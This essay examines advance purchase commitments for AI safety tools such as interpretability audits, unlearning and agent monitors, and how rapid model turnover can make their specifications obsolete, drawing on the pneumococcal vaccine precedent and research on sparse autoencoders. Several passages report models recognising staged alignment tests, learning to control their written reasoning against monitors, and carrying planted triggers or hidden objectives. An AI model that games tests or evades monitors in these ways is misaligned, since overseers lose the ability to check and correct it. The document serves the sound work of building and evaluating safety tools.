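# Product specifications for AI safety tools and the turnover of AI models

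## Buying a safety tool before it exists

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a product that does not yet exist if it meets stated requirements. Economists developed the idea for vaccines against the diseases of poor countries, and in that field it is called an advance market commitment. In 2026, as donors who had grown rich on artificial intelligence prepared to give away large sums, several writers asked whether such commitments could also buy tools that make AI safer, such as software that searches the inside of an AI system for hidden faults or a method that removes dangerous knowledge from one.

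The buyer has to write down at the start what the tool must do. These requirements are the specification, and the time between setting them and receiving the product is the delivery lag. For a vaccine, the lag can be as long as ten years, and the disease will still exist by then, though somewhat changed. AI developers, however, replace their leading systems within months.

Funders have two broad ways to pay for invention. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays a chosen team for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding pays whoever succeeds. A prize is pull funding, and so is an ordinary commercial market, as the economist Christopher Snyder observes in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*, an interview about the best-known advance purchase commitment so far. Unlike most prizes, an advance purchase commitment pays more as more of the product reaches users, so a laboratory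 demonstration alone earns nothing.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

Snyder helped design a commitment for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and sepsis. It killed up to a million children under five each year. Wyeth, later part of Pfizer, already sold a first vaccine, which covered seven strains common in rich countries and cost $180 for three doses. A second generation, covering thirteen strains and much better suited to poor countries, was in development. But new vaccines had sometimes taken twenty years to spread from rich countries to poor ones, and donors wanted to shorten the wait.

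The commitment began in 2009 with $1.5 billion. Five governments (Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia and Norway) pledged $1.45 billion, and the Gates Foundation pledged $50 million. These figures come from a 2026 post for the Center for Global Development (CGD) by the director of the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group that designs such commitments. The World Bank held the money in trust, and Gavi, the international body that buys vaccines for low-income countries, made the purchases.

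Any manufacturer could submit a vaccine. If it met the specification, called a target product profile in medicine, the manufacturer could sell doses at $7 each, with the donors' fund adding a subsidy to what Gavi paid. The profile required, among other things, protection against the serotypes, or varieties of the bacterium, that caused at least 60% of cases in the target region. A vaccine that didn't meet the profile earned no subsidy, so the donors would have owed nothing if every candidate had failed.

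*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children after ten years, and estimated that 700,000 lives had been saved. All three economists had advised on the design. It is harder to tell how much of this the commitment itself achieved. Snyder concedes that the second-generation vaccine would probably have come anyway, since rich countries would pay well for it, so the case for the commitment rests on speed. The pneumococcal rollout was about five years faster than that of a rotavirus vaccine in which Gavi invested a similar amount without a commitment of this design, but, as Snyder says, this compares only two data points. Gavi also spent $3.3 billion of its own on the pneumococcal vaccine, more than twice the donors' fund, and spending nearly $5 billion in total would have had some benefit under almost any design.

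The precedent is also an imperfect guide because the people who wrote the pneumococcal vaccine profile had more to go on than anyone writing one for an AI safety tool. Two firms already had second-generation vaccines in late-stage trials, so the profile described a kind of product that more or less existed. The economists' original target was malaria, which caused far more death and illness, but they passed it over for the pilot because the science was so difficult that even a well-designed commitment would probably have ended with no product.

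### Why the requirements come first

A government that orders a ship chooses a shipyard, and the two can settle disputes about the design during construction. A buyer who makes an advance purchase commitment does not know who the supplier will be, because the promise is open to any firm whose product meets the profile, and sometimes to any technology. (Snyder says some purists hesitate to count Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as such a commitment because the government signed contracts with individual companies.) With no known supplier to negotiate with, the buyer has to settle the requirements in the specification beforehand. Firms use it to decide what to build, investors use it to judge whether a project is likely to earn the payment, and an independent party later uses it to decide whether the buyer owes the money.

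Fixing the terms in advance also protects the supplier from a large buyer's bargaining power. Without fixed terms, once the firm has spent its money on research and factories, the buyer can bargain the price down towards the bare cost of production, and a firm that foresees this will not invest.

Mistakes about the price do fairly little harm. Snyder and his co-authors put the social value of a course of COVID-19 vaccine at roughly $6,000, while the most expensive sold for about $60, so a buyer who overpaid by a dollar lost very little. Mistakes in the specification do more harm, because if the requirements describe the wrong product, the buyer owes the full price for something of little use, or owes nothing to a firm that has built something good.

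Snyder admits that it is hard to write a profile for something that does not exist yet, but thinks designers can do it, even for a technology as remote as nuclear fusion. Fusion may be an easier case than it looks, because a fusion plant will be judged in thirty years much as it would be today, by how much power it delivers and at what cost. An AI safety tool has to work with whatever AI systems are in use when it arrives.

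### What the buyer of an AI safety tool would get

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a set of instructions, into an output by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic. Its weights are the stored numbers that determine the result, and leading models have many billions of them. Developers produce the weights through training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. Activations are the intermediate results of the arithmetic for one particular input. The model computes them afresh on every run, while the weights stay the same until somebody retrains it.

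A model's architecture specifies which operations take place, in what order, and how the results of one stage pass to the next. A dense transformer, for example, uses nearly all its weights to process every piece of text, while a mixture of experts uses only a selected portion. Two models with the same architecture can still have quite different weights. If their architectures also differ, a given part of one model may have no counterpart in the other.

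People cannot simply read a model's aims or knowledge off its weights. They usually examine a model by asking it questions and studying the answers, but good answers in a test do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, especially if the model can recognise the test. In an interpretability audit, the auditor uses the model's internal computations, mostly its activations, to look for hidden objectives, knowledge or faults. The buyer wants a finding, such as that the model pursues a goal its developers never intended, that it knows something it denies knowing, or that a certain phrase in the input switches its behaviour.

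Unlearning is meant to change a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities, such as the steps for making a dangerous pathogen, and keeps everything else. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a clever prompt or further training can bring it out. A buyer of unlearning is paying for a procedure that removes the knowledge without too much damage to the model's other abilities.

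One product delivers a report, and the other delivers an altered model. Both have to work on the internals of a model, usually one built by another company.

### How far the idea has gone

The CGD post gives a fair picture of where advance purchase commitments stand in general. It says the AI boom could bring between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending, and it offers those donors a list of ready designs worth $10 billion to $12 billion. The list ranges from water-safety sensors at about $12 million to a universal COVID-19 vaccine at up to $6.4 billion, and includes antivirals, a test for sepsis in newborns and a vaccine to cut methane from livestock. No item on it concerns AI safety. Only a handful of commitments have followed the pneumococcal one in 17 years, which the post attributes to high prices, slow design work and a shortage of institutions able to run them.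 One of the few is Frontier, a $1.8 billion promise, led by the payments company Stripe, to buy permanent carbon removal.

Delaney's *AI safety prizes* gives the most careful account of when to pay for results in AI safety. According to Delaney, this approach, called pull funding, suits a problem if nobody can predict who will solve it and judges can easily check a solution. Its drawbacks are that rivals keep useful partial results to themselves, poorer teams cannot finance years of work on the chance of a reward, and people will satisfy badly written winning conditions without solving the intended problem.

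The essay's only purchase commitment is for a set number of hardware devices that would restrict a data centre to inference, so that it could run finished models but not train new ones. Delaney rates hardware the most promising area because engineers can state what they need in a lot of technical detail. AI control, which means keeping an untrusted model in check, comes next. A funder could pay for a supervisor that runs on a weak model and flags a stronger model's malicious actions, and could set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget for it. Delaney doubts that anyone could write such a specification for alignment, which means giving a model the aims its developers intend.

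Some interpretability problems are easy to judge. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to work out the hidden trigger in a model that Jane Street had tampered with, and an entrant's answer is either right or wrong. But Delaney thinks it very possible that the field will change direction, making a prize for a particular approach much less relevant in a year. One example is the decline of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features that people can try to interpret. Under any serious commitment to buy a tool, the tool would take well over a year to arrive.

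Delaney also argues for paying late on financial grounds. Donors whose investments are growing fast can keep the money invested until there is a winner, which could more than double what they have to give. A reader pointed out beneath the essay that this works only if the donor expects better returns than the supplier does. A firm that could double its own money in a year would gain nothing from being paid £2 million next year instead of £1 million now.

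Others writing about the same wave of donations in 2026 have suggested a design closer to the vaccine model. A vendor would build an interpretability tool or an audit service to a published specification, which nobody has written yet. Donors would top up the price AI laboratories pay to use it, until use reached a set dollar amount.

The non-profit SFC is offering between $5 million and $20 million in prize money, at least $5 million of it from the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Chinese-language report *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026). The prize is for independent bodies that get leading AI laboratories to help inspect one another's safety before they deploy a model. It rewards organising inspections and does not require the winner to deliver a tool.

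### The British scheme

Among funders, the British government has come closest to buying an AI safety tool before it exists. On 31 August 2026 it opened four competitions under a £100 million scheme to buy research and development from AI start-ups. One of the four, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), is "Agent security and resilience testing", in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. An AI agent is a model that carries out a sequence of tasks with some independence, such as sending messages or changing files.

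The government's requirements for the winners are rather loose. Sovereign AI, the government unit that runs the scheme, asks on its web page *Offer Beyond Investment* for an "evidence-based, operational, and ideally automated risk management approach" that helps chief information security officers decide about specific agents in specific contexts. The approach must cover both resilience and cyber security. Applicants may instead, or in addition, offer a way to reduce an agent's risks through architecture, monitoring and controls. The challenge text contains no detection rate, list of agents or pass mark. Such general wording will not go out of date quickly, but nobody could use it to decide whether a finished product had earned its payment.

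It does not have to do that job, because the scheme does not pay on results alone. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) describes the purchases as pre-commercial research and development, with contracts of £250,000 to £10 million and money upfront for firms that need it. Winning a contract does not guarantee that the government will deploy the product (Salvador, 2026, *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*). The scheme pays for a trial with a chosen supplier, which is much closer to push funding than to the vaccine commitment.

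By December the budget had grown to £180 million, and the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts. Neither is for agent security. Doubleword will get £2 million to make AI computing cheaper for the state. In Arondite's £3.1 million defence contract, the buyer has allowed for the turnover of models by requiring a system that lets the armed forces swap AI models in and out without replacing the systems underneath. The next round opens on 7 December, according to Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026).

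Britain has an advance market commitment in AI, but it is for chips. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets aside £150 million to buy new high-performance chips for running models. The award is due in summer 2026.

As of early December 2026, no buyer has publicly announced a full advance purchase commitment for an AI safety tool. There are proposals, a prize and a research contract on offer, but no buyer has promised to pay any qualifying supplier for a tool that meets a written specification.

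### An order for 2029

Suppose a foundation decides to be the first and, in December 2026, promises $200 million for an interpretability audit tool to be delivered by December 2029. Suppliers need a definite target, so the foundation names a leading 2026 model with public weights and requires the tool to find a planted hidden objective in nine out of ten altered copies of it. A firm raises money, works for three years and passes the test, so the foundation owes it the full price.

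By then the named model may be obsolete. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a single newsletter from July 2026, covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta, and there could be many similar months over three years. If the models of 2029 have an architecture that the tool cannot read, the foundation will have spent $200 million on a working audit tool for a model that hardly anyone uses.

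The foundation could have asked for a tool that works on the leading models of 2029. But then the firm would have had nothing to test against in 2027, and its investors could not have judged whether it was on track. Or the foundation could have kept the right to rewrite the test in 2028, when it could see how the models were developing. By then the firm would have spent most of its money, and it would have had only the foundation's assurance that it could pass the new test.

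## How a specification goes out of date

The foundation's specification would be out of date in 2029 if changes in AI models since the signing meant that a tool meeting the requirements was no longer useful to the foundation. This could happen even if everyone involved had done their work well.

### Four kinds of failure

In the simplest case, a tool stops working because something it depends on has been removed. Suppose an auditor's tool gauges how sure a model is of an answer by asking the same question many times at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed this setting and two related ones from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request that includes any of them now returns an error, and models from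 Claude 4.7 onwards had already rejected anything but the default values. The tool would fail on these models even if their internal workings had not changed.

A tool may also need refitting before it can run again. Suppose a firm makes a supervisor for AI agents by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which means training OpenAI's model a little further on the firm's own examples. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the model they are based on, so the supervisor will stop working when GPT-4.1 is shut down on 14 January 2027. The firm can use the same examples and method to train a replacement, but probably on another company's model, because OpenAI's self-serve customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. If the specification required only a supervisor that worked on the day of delivery, the buyer has to pay for the replacement.

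An acceptance test can stop being informative even when the tool still works. A test of a supervisor might put an agent in staged situations where it could misbehave, and count how many bad actions the supervisor catches. If the agent recognises the staging and behaves well, the supervisor has little to catch, and its score is almost no guide to its performance in ordinary use. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has evidence that this is happening. In a study published in METR's *Notes* on 16 November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

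Finally, the tool and the test may both still be sound after the need for them has passed. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4 from its own platforms on 15 June 2026, about thirteen months after release. It has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, so an audit tool built for Opus 4 could in principle still read them and report correctly. But requests to Opus 4 now fail, so the findings would protect hardly anyone. The foundation in the example chose a model with public weights, which no developer can withdraw. The tool will therefore have something to run on in 2029, though people may no longer be using the model.

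Tools also fail for reasons unrelated to turnover. Some never worked, and others work until an adversary defeats them, for example by using further training to restore knowledge that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed. A buyer can usually tell these cases apart by running the delivered tool on a model from the time the contract was signed. If the tool fails on that model under ordinary conditions, it never worked. If it works on that model but fails on the models of 2029, turnover is the likely cause. If it fails on the old model only when someone deliberately tries to defeat it, the cause is an adversary.

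Models that recognise tests are hard to classify under this scheme. If a developer trained a model to evade a tool, the change counts as an adversary's work, but if the model got better at noticing fake surroundings only because it improved at most things, the change counts as turnover. The check also needs a copy of the old model. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access to models for comparative studies as one of the downsides of retirement. A buyer who expects a dispute about blame should therefore arrange, when signing, to keep a reference model available.

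### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting trouble has four premises:

1. The specification names features of the models in use at the signing.
2. Those features change before delivery.
3. The tool depends on the features that change.
4. Nobody can change the specification in the meantime.

If all four are true, a firm that builds exactly what the contract requires will deliver a tool that is of little use with the models current at the time. This conclusion depends on all four, although the tool could still turn out to be of little use if one were false.

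A buyer could ask for a result instead of naming model features, such as finding hidden objectives in whatever models are leading at delivery. This helps only partly, because the acceptance test has to run on a particular model and so depends on that model's features. Even a buyer who asks only for an audit is assuming that the models of 2029 will have activations that an outsider can access.

Some features change slowly. OpenAI released text-embedding-ada-002, a model that turns text into lists of numbers for use in search, in December 2022 and still offers it nearly four years later. A specification built around such a durable feature could easily outlast a three-year delivery lag, but the buyer has to pick the durable features in advance.

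A tool's designer can partly control whether it depends on things that change between models. A monitor that reads only the text a model produces doesn't need its weights or activations. In August 2025 Cheng and Kwa of METR repeated a Google DeepMind experiment on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and found evidence that the monitoring also works on other companies' models. This doesn't show that a monitor will keep working from one generation of models to the next. Such a monitor also relies on the written reasoning being a reasonably accurate guide to what the model is doing. In another METR experiment, from April 2026, four models received a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their written reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training, their average success at controlling that reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The rate is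 still low, but a monitor's designer could not count on it staying low for three years.

As for the contract, an update clause would let somebody revise the requirements, at the price of more uncertainty for the supplier.

### The arithmetic of survival

Let L be the delivery lag and G the time between model generations. Then n = L/G new generations come out before the tool arrives. If each generation makes the specification out of date with probability p, independently of the others, the specification is still current when the tool arrives with probability (1 − p)^n.

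With a lag of three years and a new generation every six months, n is 6. If each generation has a 10% chance of breaking the specification (p = 0.1), the specification's chance of survival is 0.9^6, or 53%. If p is 0.3, the chance is 0.7^6, or 12%. These values of p are illustrative, and a real buyer would have to guess at them. The formula is more useful for working out how low p must be. For a 90% chance of survival over six generations, p must be below about 1.7%, which is hard for any document about AI to achieve.

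But the formula assumes that generations are independent and that p is the same for each. A buyer who is unsure of p and uses an average will underestimate the survival rate. Suppose half of all specifications are sturdy, with p at 0.1, and half are fragile, with p at 0.5. The average p of 0.3 gives a survival rate of 12%, but the true rate across the mixture is 27%, because the sturdy half survives much more often than 12% of the time and the fragile half can't survive much less often. A specification that has survived two generations is also more likely to be sturdy, with the chance rising from 50% to 76%. A buyer can get some of this information before signing by asking whether the same requirements, written in 2023, would still have made sense for the models of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

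The formula is also too pessimistic because it treats every break as permanent. The specification only has to fit the models in use on the day of delivery, and developers might drop a feature in 2027 and restore it by 2029.

Other departures from independence add to the risk that a specification goes out of date. Small changes add up, so a specification may still work after three generations of models and fail at the fourth, even if no single generation changed much. Developers also copy one another. If one adopts a better architecture, the rest may follow within a year, so naming models from several companies protects the buyer less than it seems to.

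### Release dates and retirement dates

In practice, G seems to be about two months. endoflife.date, a public tracker of software lifetimes, lists GPT-5 as released on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. Counting only the main numbered versions, OpenAI moved to a new version eight times in that period, or once every 58 days on average. Anthropic's pace looks similar. The earliest retirement dates it gives for its current models seem to fall a year after each release. If so, five versions of Opus, one of its larger models, came out between 5 February and 22 September 2026, about two months apart.

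Counting only changes in the whole number gives a longer interval. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The choice of interval makes a great difference to the sum:

| What counts as a generation | G | Generations in three years | Survival if p = 0.1 | Survival if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each main GPT or Opus release | 2 months | 18 | 15% | 0.2% |
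| The illustrative value | 6 months | 6 | 53% | 12% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 13 months | 2.8 | 75% | 37% |

However, p should vary between rows, because a release that comes two months after the last one will usually change less than one that comes after thirteen. If three small releases together carry the same 10% risk as a single six-monthly generation, each carries about 3.5%, and the specification's chance of surviving three years is again 53%. Splitting the same progress into more releases therefore does not make the specification more likely to go out of date. The quantity to estimate is how much the relevant features change in a year.

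Retirement dates limit how long anyone can run a test on a named model. Going by the dates in their names, the three Claude 3 models of early 2024 lasted 17 to 25 months, and the 2025 models that Anthropic has already retired lasted 12 to 14 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it attributes its retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public.

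OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its general models and three months' notice for specialised ones. GPT-4 lasted 43 months, GPT-5 will have lasted 16 when it shuts down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-5.3 Chat, a specialised variant, lasted five. On this record, if the foundation's three-year contract named one of these companies' current models, that model would probably be shut down before the contract was half over. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and a buyer with $200 million at stake might want to ask about that.

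### A new release is not always a new design

These dates do not show when an architecture changed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about the design of their leading models, and a new version number could mean anything from a new architecture to more training of the same weights. Some names do not even refer to a separate model. OpenAI used to offer GPT-5 pro as a separate model, and now directs users of that model to GPT-6.1 Sol with a setting switched to "pro".

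A little evidence suggests that developers get several models out of one long training run. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unlabelled Anthropic models in a METR chart have the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different checkpoints, or saved stages, of the same underlying model. This is a guess from a chart and too weak to base a contract on, but it fits the general pattern, in which a complete redesign every two months would be very expensive.

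How much this should reassure a buyer depends on the tool. A tool that assumes a dense transformer could keep working for ten releases and then fail on the eleventh, when developers switch to a different architecture. A tool trained on one model's activations is more vulnerable, because new weights alone may require refitting it. Anthropic's removal of the temperature setting shows that a tool can break even without a new architecture.

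### The pace of capability growth

Models would become more capable even if their architecture stayed fixed, and this matters most for acceptance tests. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and are now as high as 27 hours for public models.

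A delivery lag of three years has room for ten such doublings, or a thousandfold increase, though that figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast in a contract. The doubling rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam calculates that time horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

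Naam may well be right about real work, but an acceptance test is a benchmark, and every benchmark has a limit to what it can measure. METR published *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* online in February 2026, and by 8 May it had added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR has since introduced longer tasks, which it could do because it was free to change its own test. A buyer whose contract fixed the February tasks would have been stuck with them three months into a three-year lag.

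### Whether AI agents will shorten the wait

The firm may not need three years, because AI agents also write software and run experiments. If the lag fell to one year and G stayed at six months, only two generations of models would arrive in that time, and survival would rise to 81% with p at 0.1 and 49% with p at 0.3. Agents could also refit the tool when a new model arrived.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, 21 months before the foundation's tool is due, and argues that such a system could also work on safety and alignment. Girit, Hariharan and Shor's study is already a small example of automated safety research,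 since agents did the exploring.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs. But they fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Adapting an interpretability tool to a new architecture is likely to involve this kind of code, because the tool has to collect activations while the model runs. OpenAI's figures cover AI research in general, so agents may do better or worse on safety tools.

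Agents seem to be weaker still at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Replacing an acceptance test that no longer measures what the buyer wanted requires similar judgement. Retraining a tool on a new model's activations suits agents better, because the firm can check the result automatically. Automation should therefore help most when a tool needs refitting, much less when the acceptance test is bad, and not at all when the buyer no longer needs the tool.

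The larger problem with the reply is that the same agents also speed up model development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at this so far. A small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

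Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the conclusion but grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

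If L and G shrink in the same proportion, n stays where it was and the specification is no safer. It could even be worse off, because parts of the delivery lag have little to do with research. Suppose that of the firm's 36 months, 24 go on technical work and 12 on raising money, negotiating access to models and sitting the acceptance test. If agents double the pace of the technical work, the lag falls to 24 months. If they also double the pace of model development, G falls from six months to three. The tool now meets eight generations where it used to meet six, and with p at 0.1 its chance of survival drops from 53% to 43%. (Faster progress might instead show up as bigger changes in each release, in which case G would stay the same and p would rise.)

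The reply succeeds only if agents speed up tool-making, including the paperwork, more than they speed up model development. That could happen, particularly for simple tools that need only routine refitting. But if agents cut the whole lag to a few months, the foundation would have much less reason to promise anything in 2026. It could wait until 2029 and order a tool for the models people were using then.

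## Whether interpretability audit tools carry over to new models

An interpretability audit starts from activations, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. A standard tool for translating them in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers have tried SAEs on enough different models to give a fair idea of what carries over and what a firm would have to rebuild.

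### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces an activation x for every token (a word or part of a word). The activation is a list of n numbers, where n is typically a few thousand. A single number in the list is seldom interpretable by itself. SAEs are based on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that x is roughly the sum of a few directions from a very large set. One direction might correspond to French text and another to medical advice.

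The SAE is a small network that works in two steps. The first turns x into a list z of M features, where M is much larger than n:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row for each feature, b and b_enc are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second step tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by how active it is. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss as small as possible:

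loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_M|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 2), and the SAE has three directions to build it from, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could use 2 times the first plus 2 times the second, for a penalty of 4λ, or 2.83 times the third alone, for a penalty of 2.83λ. The reconstruction is equally good either way, so training favours the single feature. Some later versions drop this penalty and keep only the K largest features. After training, someone has to work out what each feature means, usually by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model to describe what they have in common.

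These formulas do not refer to any particular model, so a firm can follow the recipe for any model whose activations it can collect. The trained SAE is much less portable. W_enc has n columns, so it accepts only activations of length n. Even if two models' activations have the same length, the 40th number in one does not correspond to the 40th in the other, because separate training runs produce different internal codes. Different layers of one model also encode information differently, so a trained SAE is specific to one layer of one model.

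A buyer who refits a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not find a particular feature again. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features.

### What refitting costs

The best figures come from Google DeepMind, which has built SAEs for two generations of its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for every layer of two smaller Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the largest. The team trained each SAE on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

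Google DeepMind had to train a new set of tools for Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the new set required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first, and has over a trillion trained parameters. Part of the increase in storage is because the second set covers more models and includes other kinds of tool. Google's *Gemma Scope* web page still offers the first set, but only for people working with Gemma 2.

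An auditor may not need every layer. By Lieberum and colleagues' figures, the activations from one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model take up about 100 tebibytes, or 0.5% of the total. But the largest Gemma model in either set has 27 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are probably far bigger.

### Later versions and relatives of the same model

Refitting takes much less work if the new model descends from the old one. Developers usually train a base model to predict text and then train it further into a chat model that follows instructions. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three small models, then tested each SAE on the other version. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model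 became at predicting text.

The Mistral-7B chat model had a prediction loss of 1.70 with its original activations. The loss rose to 1.78 when the activations were replaced with reconstructions from the chat model's own sparse autoencoder (SAE), and to 1.80 with reconstructions from the base model's SAE. Setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37, so the base model's SAE transferred very well. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. Gemma v1 2B did not, apparently because chat training had changed its weights much more than usual.

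These scores exclude the fewer than 1% of activations with extremely large values, where the swapped SAEs failed badly. Most of these occur at special tokens, such as the one marking the start of a text. Kissane and colleagues fixed the failure by further training the base model's SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, whereas training an SAE from scratch had taken 800 million. This would help a firm trying to keep up with a release every two months. If all 18 releases in a three-year delivery lag came from one base model, one full training run and 17 short ones would take 885 million tokens, compared with 14.4 billion for 18 full runs. But outsiders don't know how many releases share a base model.

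An SAE can also score well on prediction and still miss what an auditor most needs to find. When Lieberum and colleagues tried the same swap on Gemma 2, the base model's SAEs raised the chat model's loss barely more than the chat model's own SAEs did, but they reconstructed its activations less accurately. The team guesses that chat training mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next word. An objective that a model picked up by accident in later training could be one of those new features, and an SAE from the base model might miss it while scoring almost perfectly on prediction. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) work on crosscoders, which are better suited to this problem. A crosscoder learns one shared set of features for the base and chat models, so an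 auditor can see which concepts appeared or shifted during the later training.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved SAEs between models of different sizes. They trained a simple map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, to convert the small model's activations into approximations of the large model's, and a second map for the reverse direction. They then combined both maps with the SAE's own matrices to produce an SAE for the large model without training one. The transferred SAE was better than a random one but still poor. When moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, it left as much as 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained. It was more useful as a starting point for further training, which in a pair of Pythia models took 30% to 50% less compute than training a good SAE from scratch.

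A simpler tool, the linear probe, transferred better. It is a single direction that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property of the input. Chen and colleagues transferred a probe from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one without retraining it, and found it about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Vectors that make a model reply in another language transferred well for some languages and badly for others.

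The models in each of these pairs came from one family and were trained on the same data. A buyer in 2029 would more likely be switching between generations trained on different data, perhaps by different companies, and these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

### New architectures

In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier one, while a recurrent model carries forward a compressed summary of what it has read. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three tools designed for transformers on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. One tool, steering, adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Its effect was slightly weaker, shifting the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with at most 0.2 in a similar transformer. Another, the tuned lens,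 extracts the model's provisional prediction of the next word from each layer. It behaved much as it does in transformers.

The third test was closest to an audit. The team trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained probes on easy questions without Bob and applied them to hard questions with Bob. The probes could pick out the correct answers from the activations even when the models gave wrong ones. They scored above 70% on a measure where guessing gets 50%.

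All three tools needed refitting but not redesigning, probably because Mamba and RWKV, like transformers, have a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result. The tuned lens, for example, reads the residual stream and does not use the mechanism that gives a transformer access to earlier tokens. An audit tool may therefore need only refitting to work on a new architecture that keeps the residual stream.

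A mixture-of-experts model adds a router, which chooses the experts, or portions of the model, that process each token. An auditor can still apply an SAE to the activations, but may also want to know why the router chose those experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses SAE features to explain these choices. Researchers dispute whether models represent all concepts as directions, but the assumption is safer here than elsewhere. A router usually applies a single linear map, so only information represented as directions can affect its choices.

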